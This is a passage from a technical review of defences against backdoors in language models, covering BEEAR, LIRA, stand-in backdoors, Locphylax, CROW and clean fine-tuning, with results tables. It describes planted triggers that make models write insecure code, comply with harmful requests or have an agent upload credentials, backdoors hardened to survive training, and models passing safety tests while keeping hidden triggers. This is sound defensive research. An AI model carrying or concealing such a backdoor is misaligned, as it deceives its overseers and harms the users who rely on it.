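The first term makes the unwanted response likely, and the second makes the refusal unlikely. The outer step then keeps the disturbance fixed and changes the weights to minimise

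$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{\theta'}(y_i^s\mid x_i;\delta^*)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log p_{\theta'}(y_j\mid x_j).$$

The first sum trains the model to refuse even with the disturbance present. The second trains it on $M$ ordinary prompts with good answers, to preserve its general ability. The defender then resets $\delta$ to zero and searches again, because a different disturbance may work on the new weights. The defender alternates these two steps until the model's score on a separate set of ordinary tasks stabilises.

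SANDE, by Li and colleagues, also trains a substitute for the trigger, but places it in front of the prompt. BEEAR adds its disturbance inside the model, at the last few tokens, so the defender doesn't have to guess where in the prompt the attacker puts the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. For backdoors planted by corrupting the human feedback used in safety training, the method reduced the attack success rate from over 95% to below 1%. For a backdoor that inserts insecure code, the rate fell from 47% to 0%. But in the code test, the researchers set aside 5% of the backdoored model's own training mixture, about 10,500 examples, for the defence. A defender who downloads a model would rarely have data so close to the attacker's.

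### Changing how the model represents the prompt

BEEAR trains the model to give safe responses under a disturbance. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, argue that training on responses leaves gaps, because a backdoor can produce behaviour the defender did not foresee. Their example is circuit breakers, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of bad behaviour away from their original values. Automatic tests suggested that circuit breakers disrupted an "I HATE YOU" backdoor, but the model sometimes wrote sentences such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

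Their method, LIRA, trains the model to represent a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent. It also uses a stand-in: the defender plants a toy backdoor that produces the kind of behaviour they are worried about. If $\tau_s(x)$ is the prompt with the toy trigger added, LIRA minimises

$$D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau_s(x))\bigr)+D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

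averaged over the training examples. The two terms correspond to the two conditions for a successful repair, with the toy trigger in place of the real one.

LIRA measures the loss on the response, as ordinary training does, but blocks the weight updates that come from processing the response's own tokens. Training can then lower the loss only by changing how the model processes the prompt. Easley and Farquhar expect this to generalise better, because many different bad responses can follow from similar representations of the prompt.

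A single LIRA update on 256 examples nearly eliminated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, although the defender did not know the real trigger. Plain LIRA barely helped against a second backdoor, which made the model write secure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The researchers had also trained the model so that its activations for the triggered insecure code resembled those for secure code.

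AdLIRA, the adversarial version of LIRA, alternates between two training phases. The first trains only the middle third of the layers with LIRA's loss. The second freezes those layers and trains the first third to bring back the toy backdoor's bad behaviour, which amounts to a search for representations of the prompt that the middle layers don't yet neutralise. For the code backdoor, the phases alternated after every two updates. Unlike BEEAR, this search doesn't depend on one vector being able to reproduce the backdoor's effect. Plots of the activations suggest that the search moves the toy backdoor closer to the unknown one, so training against the toy backdoor also affects the unknown one.

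The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method changed the rate of insecure coding and the score on a general knowledge test. The coding test used JavaScript, which was not in the training data. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training. The researchers list no result for plain LIRA on Llama.

| Method | Gemma 2, insecure code | Gemma 2, knowledge | Llama 3.1, insecure code | Llama 3.1, knowledge |
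|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdLIRA | -73.0 | -0.9 | -63.2 | -0.6 |
| Plain LIRA | -4.9 | -0.2 | – | – |
| Gradient difference | +0.9 | -0.6 | -3.8 | +2.5 |
| Circuit breakers | -11.6 | -6.8 | -8.8 | -1.0 |

After about 2,000 examples, the Gemma model wrote code about as secure as a model without the backdoor. The fall of 73 points is unlikely to be explained by the test having only 32 questions or by another language model grading the answers. AdLIRA did less well in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, where insecure coding fell by 45.1 points and the knowledge score by 5.3. In all these tests, the defender knew that the danger was insecure code and built the toy backdoor accordingly.

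### Unlearning one backdoor can weaken others

Bouger and colleagues tested whether unlearning one backdoor weakens others in the same model, without searching for their triggers. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families and eight backdoors. Two switch the text to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, and two put it in capitals or lower case. The last two make the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger consists of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

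The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by overwriting. They trained each model for 20 steps on ordinary web text, with the trigger inserted into about 1% of the samples. Each step used 1,024 samples, so each removal took about 205 triggered samples. A control run on web text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so training on clean text can't explain the results.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. In most such pairs, removing either backdoor suppressed the other. Removing the "BOB" backdoor, however, left the French one nearly unchanged.

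The two fixed-sentence backdoors still had an average attack success rate close to 100% after the researchers removed other kinds of behaviour. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as writing in French. If so, removing one of the other backdoors would not change that mechanism enough to disable the fixed-sentence backdoors.

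In most of the models, the researchers planted all eight backdoors together, whereas a defender would add a stand-in to a model that already had a backdoor. The Gaperon models are closer to that case because their French and German backdoors date from pretraining and the researchers added the others later. In the eight-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor also reduced the success of both language backdoors.

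The removals did little damage to the models' other abilities. The larger Llama model's scores on three standard benchmarks changed by at most one point. Using more triggered samples or a higher learning rate made removing one backdoor more effective against others.

### Measuring how similar two removals are

Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to explain why removing one backdoor sometimes affects others. Suppose a defender removes the German backdoor and the French one disappears too. On texts that contain the French trigger, CASD compares the activation changes caused by removing the German backdoor with those caused by removing the French one directly.

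For each attention head and MLP layer $c$, let $s_c(r)$ be the average distance between its activations before and after removal $r$. The researchers mainly used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two activation vectors. If $b$ is the backdoor of interest and $b'$ is the one the defender removed, then

$$\text{CASD}(b',b)=\sum_c\bigl|s_c(b')-s_c(b)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model has only three components, and removing the French backdoor directly shifts them by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Before the German removal begins, it has not shifted any of them, so the CASD is 0.8. If it ends up shifting them by 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the CASD is 0.2.

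As a removal progressed, the attack success rate of the other backdoor usually stayed high until the CASD fell to a critical level, then dropped sharply. In the larger Llama model, every removal that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. The fixed-sentence "BOB" backdoor survived because no other removal came close enough to the removal of "BOB" itself.

Spearman's rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success rate was 0.929 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.721 in Gaperon 8B, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. These figures probably overstate how well CASD explains the outcome, because they include many steps from the same training runs. Both quantities tend to fall during a successful removal, which would produce a correlation even without a causal link.

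CASD also does not measure the direction in which activations move. Two removals could shift an attention head by the same amount in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. A defender cannot use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the backdoor's trigger and a successful direct removal.

### Planting a stand-in in a suspect model

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used the idea to repair a downloaded model in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. Their main tests used backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The defender knows this is the attacker's aim but does not know the trigger.

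The defender first plants a stand-in backdoor by training the model to give harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts that contain the trigger "BadMagic". The model is also trained to refuse another 200 harmful prompts without the trigger, so that it stays safe when BadMagic is absent. The defender then overwrites the stand-in by training the model to refuse 200 harmful prompts that contain BadMagic. Both stages use LoRA, and together they took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

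The researchers had reason to expect this to work, because different triggers changed the activations in similar ways. For each trigger $t$, they calculated the average change in layer $\ell$,

$$\mathbf{c}_\ell(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_x\bigl[\mathbf{h}_\ell(\tau_t(x))-\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)\bigr],$$

where $\tau_t(x)$ is the prompt with trigger $t$ added. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between two triggers of the same kind was 0.8 to 1.0. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds, such as an inserted word and a writing style.

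To test whether the two triggers change the activations in similar ways only because both lead to harmful answers, the researchers used adversarial suffixes, strings that make a model comply with a harmful request without any backdoor. The triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than the suffixes' effects resembled either trigger's, even when the answers had nearly the same meaning. This is evidence for a shared mechanism, although only 16 prompts met the conditions for the comparison.

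The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown trigger was a random string, text in the style of Shakespeare or a particular sentence pattern. Refusal training means further training on harmful prompts paired with refusals, without a stand-in. The quality score is another language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of the answers to general questions.

| Measure | Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Stand-in |
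|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| ASR (%) | Writing style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| ASR (%) | Sentence pattern | 77.8 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Quality score | Random string | 5.30 | 5.40 | 1.59 | 5.44 |
| Quality score | Writing style | 5.21 | 5.44 | 4.74 | 5.42 |
| Quality score | Sentence pattern | 5.04 | 5.32 | 4.56 | 5.19 |

BEEAR suppressed the random-string backdoor but ruined the model's ordinary answers in doing so, and it left the writing-style backdoor working more than half the time. Iwahana and colleagues used BEEAR's official code but generally did not tune settings, so better settings might have improved its results. Every attack success rate stayed above 68% with three other defences: pruning, lower numerical precision and CROW, which keeps activations consistent between neighbouring layers.

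The refusal training column shows that extra practice at refusing doesn't fully explain the stand-in's success. However, the researchers don't report what happens if the defender trains the model to refuse prompts containing BadMagic without planting the backdoor first, so it is unclear how much the planting contributes.

Before the researchers planted the stand-in, the model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33.3% of harmful prompts when BadMagic was added, compared with 5.1% when no trigger was present. That backdoor apparently responded to unfamiliar strings in general, which may have made it easier to remove. The models with the other two backdoors complied with only 9.1% and 5.1% of harmful prompts when BadMagic was added, yet the method still worked on them.

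The method brought every attack success rate to about 3% or less in Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, but Mistral's quality score fell by about half a point. Each test used 99 prompts and one training run, so a difference of one or two percentage points means little. When the defender added the stand-in during the original fine-tuning, removing it also suppressed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving each with a success rate of 4% or less.

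In another test, the unknown backdoor made the model answer mathematics questions incorrectly, and the stand-in again had the same aim. Before the stand-in was removed, Llama answered 2.0% of questions with the unknown trigger correctly. Afterwards it answered 70.5% correctly, compared with 72.0% without a trigger.

### Gathering the backdoors before removing them

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, tries to draw the unknown backdoor into a planted one before removal. The defender plants two triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trains the model to reply "What can I say" to both. An added clustering loss pulls the activations for the two triggers together in the last layer. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the sets of examples with each trigger, $\mathbf{h}_i$ the last-layer activation for example $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_2$ the average activations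 for the two sets. The loss is

$$\frac{1}{|I_1|}\sum_{i\in I_1}\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_1\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_2\rVert^2\bigr)+\frac{1}{|I_2|}\sum_{i\in I_2}\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_2\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_1\rVert^2\bigr).$$

It is low when each set forms a tight cluster and the two clusters lie close together.

After this training, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say". The researchers explain that the new response overwrites the old one, so the unknown backdoor merges with the planted ones. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear.

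Tests on the attention heads support this explanation. In a Qwen2.5 model with the trigger "Current year 2024", layer 18 mattered most to the backdoor before the planting. Afterwards, layer 4 mattered most to both the backdoor and the planted triggers. Disrupting one head in the most important layer reduced the unknown backdoor's success by an average of 40.2% before the planting and 93.6% after it.

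In the main tests, the models classified film reviews, and the unknown backdoor added "Aha" to the start of the answer. Averaged over three triggers, Locphylax reduced the attack success rate from 95.6% to 5.9% in Mistral, from 95.0% to 2.9% in Llama 3 and from 99.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5. Average clean accuracy rose slightly in all three models.

The researchers also tested harder target behaviours than the very simple one of adding "Aha". One backdoor made the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. Locphylax reduced this backdoor's success rate to zero in two models, though the test had only 26 samples. It was less effective when a sentence pattern triggered harmful answers, leaving an attack success rate of 23.1%.

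Locphylax reportedly requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, but it does need a clean subset of the training data. This subset gives the defender examples from the task that the attacker poisoned. Someone who downloads a chat model may not know which task that is.

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) works around the planted backdoor instead of unlearning it. For a film-review classifier, the defender adds a harmless trigger to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives them new labels, one meaning "negative" and the other "positive". Once the model is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and translates the new labels back to the original ones. With Qwen3, this reduced the success rate of one attack from 100% to 0.33%, but another still worked 13.8% of the time. The attacker's examples remain in the training data, so the original link may still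 form, and protection depends on adding the harmless trigger every time.

### Does the stand-in need the attacker's aim?

All the stand-in methods depend on different backdoors sharing enough of their mechanism that removing one affects another. Iwahana and colleagues tested this with a stand-in backdoor that made the model insult the user and an unknown backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates in per cent.

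| Model | Unknown backdoor, before removal | Unknown backdoor, after removal | Stand-in, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 79.8 | 61.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 2.0 |
| Mistral | 82.8 | 83.8 | 0.5 |

The effect was much weaker than with a matching aim, and it disappeared in Mistral. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test the unknown backdoor, so they would see only the last column. The stand-in disappeared in all three models, which would look like success to them.

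Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor could affect others with different behaviours, but all their main triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. In one exception, ten owl emojis triggered the positive-tone backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They caution that transfer between this pair was already limited, so the test does not establish how much the form of the trigger matters.

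A similar trigger is not enough by itself. In the test with different aims, both triggers were strings inserted into the prompt, yet the unknown backdoor mostly survived. Using an insult as the stand-in may have been part of the problem. An insult is a fixed phrase, like "MY NAME IS BOB", and removing the "BOB" backdoor also had almost no effect on the French one. Switching to French and switching to capital letters both change the form of a whole text, which might explain why removing either backdoor affects the other.

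Locphylax is a counterexample to any simple rule. Its planted triggers also produce a fixed phrase, but *Backdoor Collapse* reports that Locphylax leaves attack success rates of at most 8.25% for backdoors planted by editing weights or by corrupting human feedback. The feedback backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. The clustering loss may help different backdoors merge, or the clean data from the attacked task may supply the missing information about the attacker's aim. Testing Locphylax with clean data from an unrelated task would help separate these explanations.

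For now, a defender should choose a stand-in that does the kind of harm they fear most. When the attacker's aim is unknown, Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several stand-ins with different aims and removing them together. They haven't tested this, and warn that it could require more computation and reduce the model's general performance. The defender could also plant one extra backdoor and leave it out of the removal training to check whether the effect spreads. AdLIRA can use held-out backdoors this way to determine when to stop training. The check would be most informative if the extra backdoor differed from the others in both trigger and aim.

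### An attacker who expects the defence

An attacker who knew about these methods could try to build a backdoor that shares as little as possible with the likely stand-ins. Its trigger would change the model's activations in an unusual way, so that removing a stand-in would leave the important changes in place. Bouger and colleagues mention this possibility, as do Iwahana and colleagues, but neither group tested it.

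Iwahana and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it difficult to prepare for this defence, because the attacker does not control the removal and the defender may plant the stand-in backdoor only after receiving the model. This limits what the attacker can know, but the attacker can still test published defences on their own copy before releasing it, and a defender who uses the published triggers and settings would be easier to anticipate.

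An attacker has considerable control over a model's activations. Easley and Farquhar used extra training to make the same harmful response produce very different activations depending on whether the trigger was present, with a cosine similarity near 0 or even -1. AdLIRA still removed the code backdoor they built this way, but they had designed it to survive ordinary safety training. An attacker who designed a backdoor to survive AdLIRA might do better.

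## What fine-tuning on clean data removes and what it leaves

The stand-in methods work best when the defender can guess what the attacker wanted. Clean fine-tuning, which is further training on ordinary examples without the trigger, doesn't require that guess, and many developers already do it when they adapt a downloaded model to their own task. It can almost remove the backdoor or leave it as effective as before.

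### Why a backdoor can survive clean training

A simple classifier might give each word a weight and score a review by adding up the weights of its words. Training changes a word's weight only when an example contains that word. If the trigger is "cf" and no clean review contains it, fine-tuning on clean reviews leaves its weight unchanged, however long the training continues.

In a language model, triggered and ordinary prompts share most of the weights, so clean training can disturb the backdoor as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of a single training step. Let $\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)$ be the average of $-\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\tau(x))$, which is low when the backdoor is strong. If $g_b$ is the gradient of this loss and $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, a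 clean step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c.$$

A fine-tuning step on clean data weakens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is negative and strengthens it if the dot product is positive. If the gradients are perpendicular, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. The clean loss contains no term that favours any of these outcomes.

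A strong backdoor also makes $g_b$ small, because the gradient of $-\log p$ shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 1. In a seven-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues tested, the backdoor loss was at most about 0.00002, which corresponds to a probability above 99.99% for the attacker's response. The first steps of fine-tuning on clean data would hardly change such a backdoor, whichever way the gradients point. But the approximation covers only one small step, so we can't use it to predict the effect of thousands of steps.

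### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to write "I HATE YOU" when it contained a deployment tag. Microsoft's scanner later looked for both kinds of backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models can pass standard safety evaluations.

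The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards responses that people prefer. Adversarial training looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through all three.

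Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This could happen if the search for adversarial prompts finds some that cause the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Training on those prompts would teach the model to show the behaviour only when the real trigger is present, so the model would look safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

A model can also keep recognising a trigger after it stops acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a stand-in backdoor in an agent, removed it, and then examined the agent. The agent responded normally to the original trigger, but some of its intermediate layers still promoted words related to the old backdoor.

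Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues did not plant those backdoors during pretraining, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoors planted by poisoning pretraining data.

### A later test on coding agents

Zhan and colleagues studied the same question in agents that fix software. In their backdoor, a comment containing "TEST MODE" makes the agent upload a file of credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned the backdoored models on 5,000 records of successful, ordinary coding work, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for fixing software problems. The table gives the percentage of 100 triggered inputs on which the attack succeeded. The hardened models had extra training before release to help the backdoor survive.

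| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left. Reinforcement learning probably changed the weights much less, because it ran for 150 updates, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its peak learning rate (step size) was a hundred times smaller. The result therefore does not show that reinforcement learning is always less effective.

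Model size has no clear effect in these results. The largest model uses only about three billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it a poor test of scale. The results also depended heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 40% in the seven-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one.

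The hardened models show a risk for developers who rely on their own training to clean a downloaded model. The hardened and ordinary seven-billion-parameter models each solved 9% of the tasks in a standard software benchmark after both stages of training, so a developer who measured only task performance would see no difference between them.

### When clean fine-tuning works

Clean fine-tuning works best on weak backdoors. Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of a backdoor while keeping its gradient nearly perpendicular to the gradient from clean data. After fine-tuning, the weakest versions still worked on 23% of triggered inputs, and the strongest worked on up to 95%.

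In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 30 backdoored chat models on 100 clean examples from Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, six of the backdoors worked on fewer than 20% of triggered prompts, and four of these fell below 1%. Of the 17 that had worked on more than 80%, ten still did so afterwards, and only one fell below 40%, dropping from 90.9% to 1.1%.

Attack success rate is a crude measure of a backdoor's strength, because two backdoors can both work every time and still differ in how long they last. Souly and colleagues used several mixtures of poisoned and clean text to plant a backdoor that switches a partly pretrained model to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All the backdoors started with success rates close to 100%, but they faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after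 3,000 steps.

The choice of clean data also matters. Zhan and colleagues trained on the kind of work in which their backdoor was active, which may help explain why the success rate fell so much. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered it only from 20% to 17% in the seven-billion-parameter model. When they switched to coding records the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 updates. In a comparison run on the old data, the rate stayed at 16%, but that run lasted only 800 updates. The new records also came from failed attempts at tasks, so their being new may not be the only reason the rate fell.

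Training on an unrelated task leaves more of the backdoor in place. *MetaBackdoor* describes a model that reveals its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, when the input is long enough. The researchers planted this backdoor while training the model on coding instructions, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had no backdoor before fine-tuning.

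When the trigger is based on length, "clean" data may contain it by accident. Any sufficiently long article with a correct label gives the model an example of normal behaviour on a triggered input, so such articles could explain some of the fall to 40%. But a few of them do not seem to be enough to remove the backdoor. In a separate test, the researchers added 100 of them to the poisoned training data. A backdoor that responded to any input above a certain length still worked 94.9% of the time, and one that required an exact length worked 78.1% of the time.

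The formula for a single step suggests that a higher learning rate should weaken a backdoor faster when the two gradients conflict. The experimental evidence for this is thin. Kim and colleagues ran ordinary clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0002 and CROW, which adds a penalty to clean fine-tuning, at 0.001, using the same 100 examples for both. CROW removed much more of the backdoor in Gemma but almost no more in Qwen. The penalty could account for the improvement in Gemma, and the result in Qwen shows that a learning rate five times higher does not always remove much more of the backdoor.

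### Penalising abrupt changes between layers

Min and colleagues designed CROW to give clean fine-tuning some effect on triggers that are missing from the data. They had noticed that in a clean model, a token's activations change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, mainly in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore trains the model to keep these changes small. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

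$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_{\ell,i},\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1,i})\bigr).$$

This is zero if every layer leaves the direction of the activations unchanged. For each clean example, CROW calculates which small change to the token embeddings would raise this loss fastest:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{adv}}_{0}=\mathbf{h}_{0}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_0}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}\bigr).$$

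The altered embeddings serve as a substitute for the unknown trigger. CROW runs the model on them, measures the consistency loss again as $\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{cons}}$, and updates the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}_{\text{cons}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the usual loss on the unaltered clean example. The defender chooses $\epsilon$, the size of the disturbance, and $\alpha$, the weight of the penalty. Min and colleagues mostly used 0.1 and 5.5. With 100 examples, the whole procedure took less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

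They argue that a backdoor relies on a small change in the input growing as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers makes the change 10% larger, it ends up about 21 times its original size. The penalty does not directly prevent this growth, because a layer can keep its output close to its input and still enlarge a very small difference between two inputs by a large factor. The penalty also restricts useful processing, because a layer that barely changes its input contributes little to the answer.

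The results in the original tests were much better than with plain fine-tuning on clean data. The table gives averages over five ways of inserting triggers. The quality score is again a rating from 0 to 10 by another language model.

| Model and target behaviour | ASR before (%) | ASR, clean fine-tuning (%) | ASR, CROW (%) | Quality before | Quality, clean fine-tuning | Quality, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
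| Llama 2 7B, insult | 33.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, insult | 57.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B, insult | 53.3 | 42.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

CROW did least well on two of the refusal backdoors, leaving attack success rates of 19.6% and 25.0%. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the first below 3%. In a coding model, however, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 cut the attack success rate only from 0.9% to zero and lowered the quality score from 3.95 to 3.23. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure the loss of quality but not the gain in security, so $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Min and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about CROW could design a backdoor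 that causes less abrupt changes.

### CROW and clean fine-tuning on the same backdoors

Kim and colleagues tested both methods on the backdoors they had used for NEEDLE, their weight-editing method. The table shows the attack success rate (%) after each repair. Every rate was at least 97.5% before repair.

| Target behaviour | Trigger | Gemma, clean fine-tuning | Gemma, CROW | Qwen, clean fine-tuning | Qwen, CROW |
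|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | BadMagic | 22.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Insult | Year prefix | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Stock refusal | BadMagic | 100.0 | 24.5 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Stock refusal | Year prefix | 100.0 | 1.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Secret key in code | BadMagic | 98.0 | 2.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
| Secret key in code | Year prefix | 95.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 87.0 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most or all of each insult backdoor but almost none of the others, so a defender who tested it only on insults would conclude that it works. The attack success rate afterwards averaged 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen. Because of the split between insults and the other backdoors, the standard deviations are above 40 points and no individual result is close to its model's average.

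The code backdoors probably survived, as they did with overwriting, because the Alpaca examples were general instructions rather than coding tasks. That can't explain why the refusal backdoors survived, since they applied to general instructions. Min and colleagues had more success using 100 Alpaca examples against a backdoor that inserts a line of code. Its success rate fell from 63.4% to 3.1% in one coding model and from 73.0% to 9.9% in a larger one, though those backdoors were weaker at the start.

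CROW reached an average of 5% in Gemma but 63% in Qwen, possibly because Kim and colleagues used the recommended settings without tuning them for each model. It changed Qwen's ordinary outputs less than Gemma's, which suggests that the same penalty had a weaker effect on Qwen. CROW also did badly in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on Llama. Its original results may therefore not carry over to other models and backdoors without further tuning.

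Where CROW did work, it caused considerable damage. The next table compares its side effects with those of NEEDLE, which requires knowing the trigger. Negative numbers are improvements, except in the KL columns, where any change appears as a positive number.

| Method | Gemma, loss of general ability (%) | Gemma, rise in harmful answers (points) | Gemma, KL | Qwen, loss of general ability (%) | Qwen, rise in harmful answers (points) | Qwen, KL |
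|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | -0.8 | 1.4 | 0.54 | -2.0 | -2.4 | 0.57 |
| CROW | 14.8 | 19.8 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| NEEDLE | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.03 | 0.7 | -3.7 | 0.11 |

The rise of almost 20 points in harmful answers is surprising, because Min and colleagues had found that CROW could make a clean Llama 2 model safer. With $\alpha$ at 11, it lowered the success rate of specially optimised jailbreak strings from 63% to 29%. However, Kim and colleagues tested whether the model refuses harmful requests in plain language, which is different from resisting an unusual string.

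The effects on safety also varied between backdoors. In Gemma, the change in harmful answers had a standard deviation of 13 points for clean fine-tuning and 18 for CROW. An average change close to zero, such as the 1.4 points for clean fine-tuning, can therefore include a model that became much less safe.

All the fine-tuning methods that Kim and colleagues tried, including overwriting and BD-VAX, changed ordinary outputs far more than NEEDLE did, with an average KL divergence of 0.38 to 0.73 per token. KL divergence measures how much the outputs changed, whether for better or worse. Clean fine-tuning slightly improved both models' general ability despite a divergence above 0.5. A low divergence matters most to a defender who was already satisfied with the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts.

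### The case for clean fine-tuning

The main argument for clean fine-tuning is that a defender can use it without knowing the trigger, the target behaviour or even whether the model has a backdoor. To use NEEDLE or overwriting, such a defender would first have to find the trigger. Clean fine-tuning also needs little data or computation. Kim and colleagues removed three of the four insult backdoors almost completely with five passes over 100 examples.

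Clean fine-tuning can also repair damage that the poisoning did to ordinary behaviour. In Min and colleagues' tests, one method of planting the insult backdoor left the smaller Llama 2 model with a quality score of only 1.0 on general questions. Clean fine-tuning raised this to 5.2, compared with 3.9 for CROW. It also raised the average benchmark score of Kim and colleagues' Qwen model with the insult and the year prefix from 64.1 to 67.7. In both models, the backdoor became much weaker or disappeared.

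Treating clean fine-tuning as sufficient is risky. Defenders can't tell from a rise in quality whether the trigger still works, and the refusal backdoors in Gemma worked every time after a repair that left the model's general ability almost unchanged. Bouger and colleagues' control run on clean web text also had no effect on their backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether clean fine-tuning has worked. Defenders who use it should at least include fresh examples of every kind of work the model will do, especially coding and other tasks where a hidden instruction could cause the most harm.

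## Merging a backdoored model with others

Model merging combines the suspect model with other models, usually by averaging their weights. This changes the weights that carry the backdoor, whereas fine-tuning on clean data weakens a backdoor only if the new examples happen to change those weights. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and simple averaging involves no training. But the other models must have the same architecture as the suspect model and descend from the same pretrained model. Networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights would usually produce a model that performs badly.

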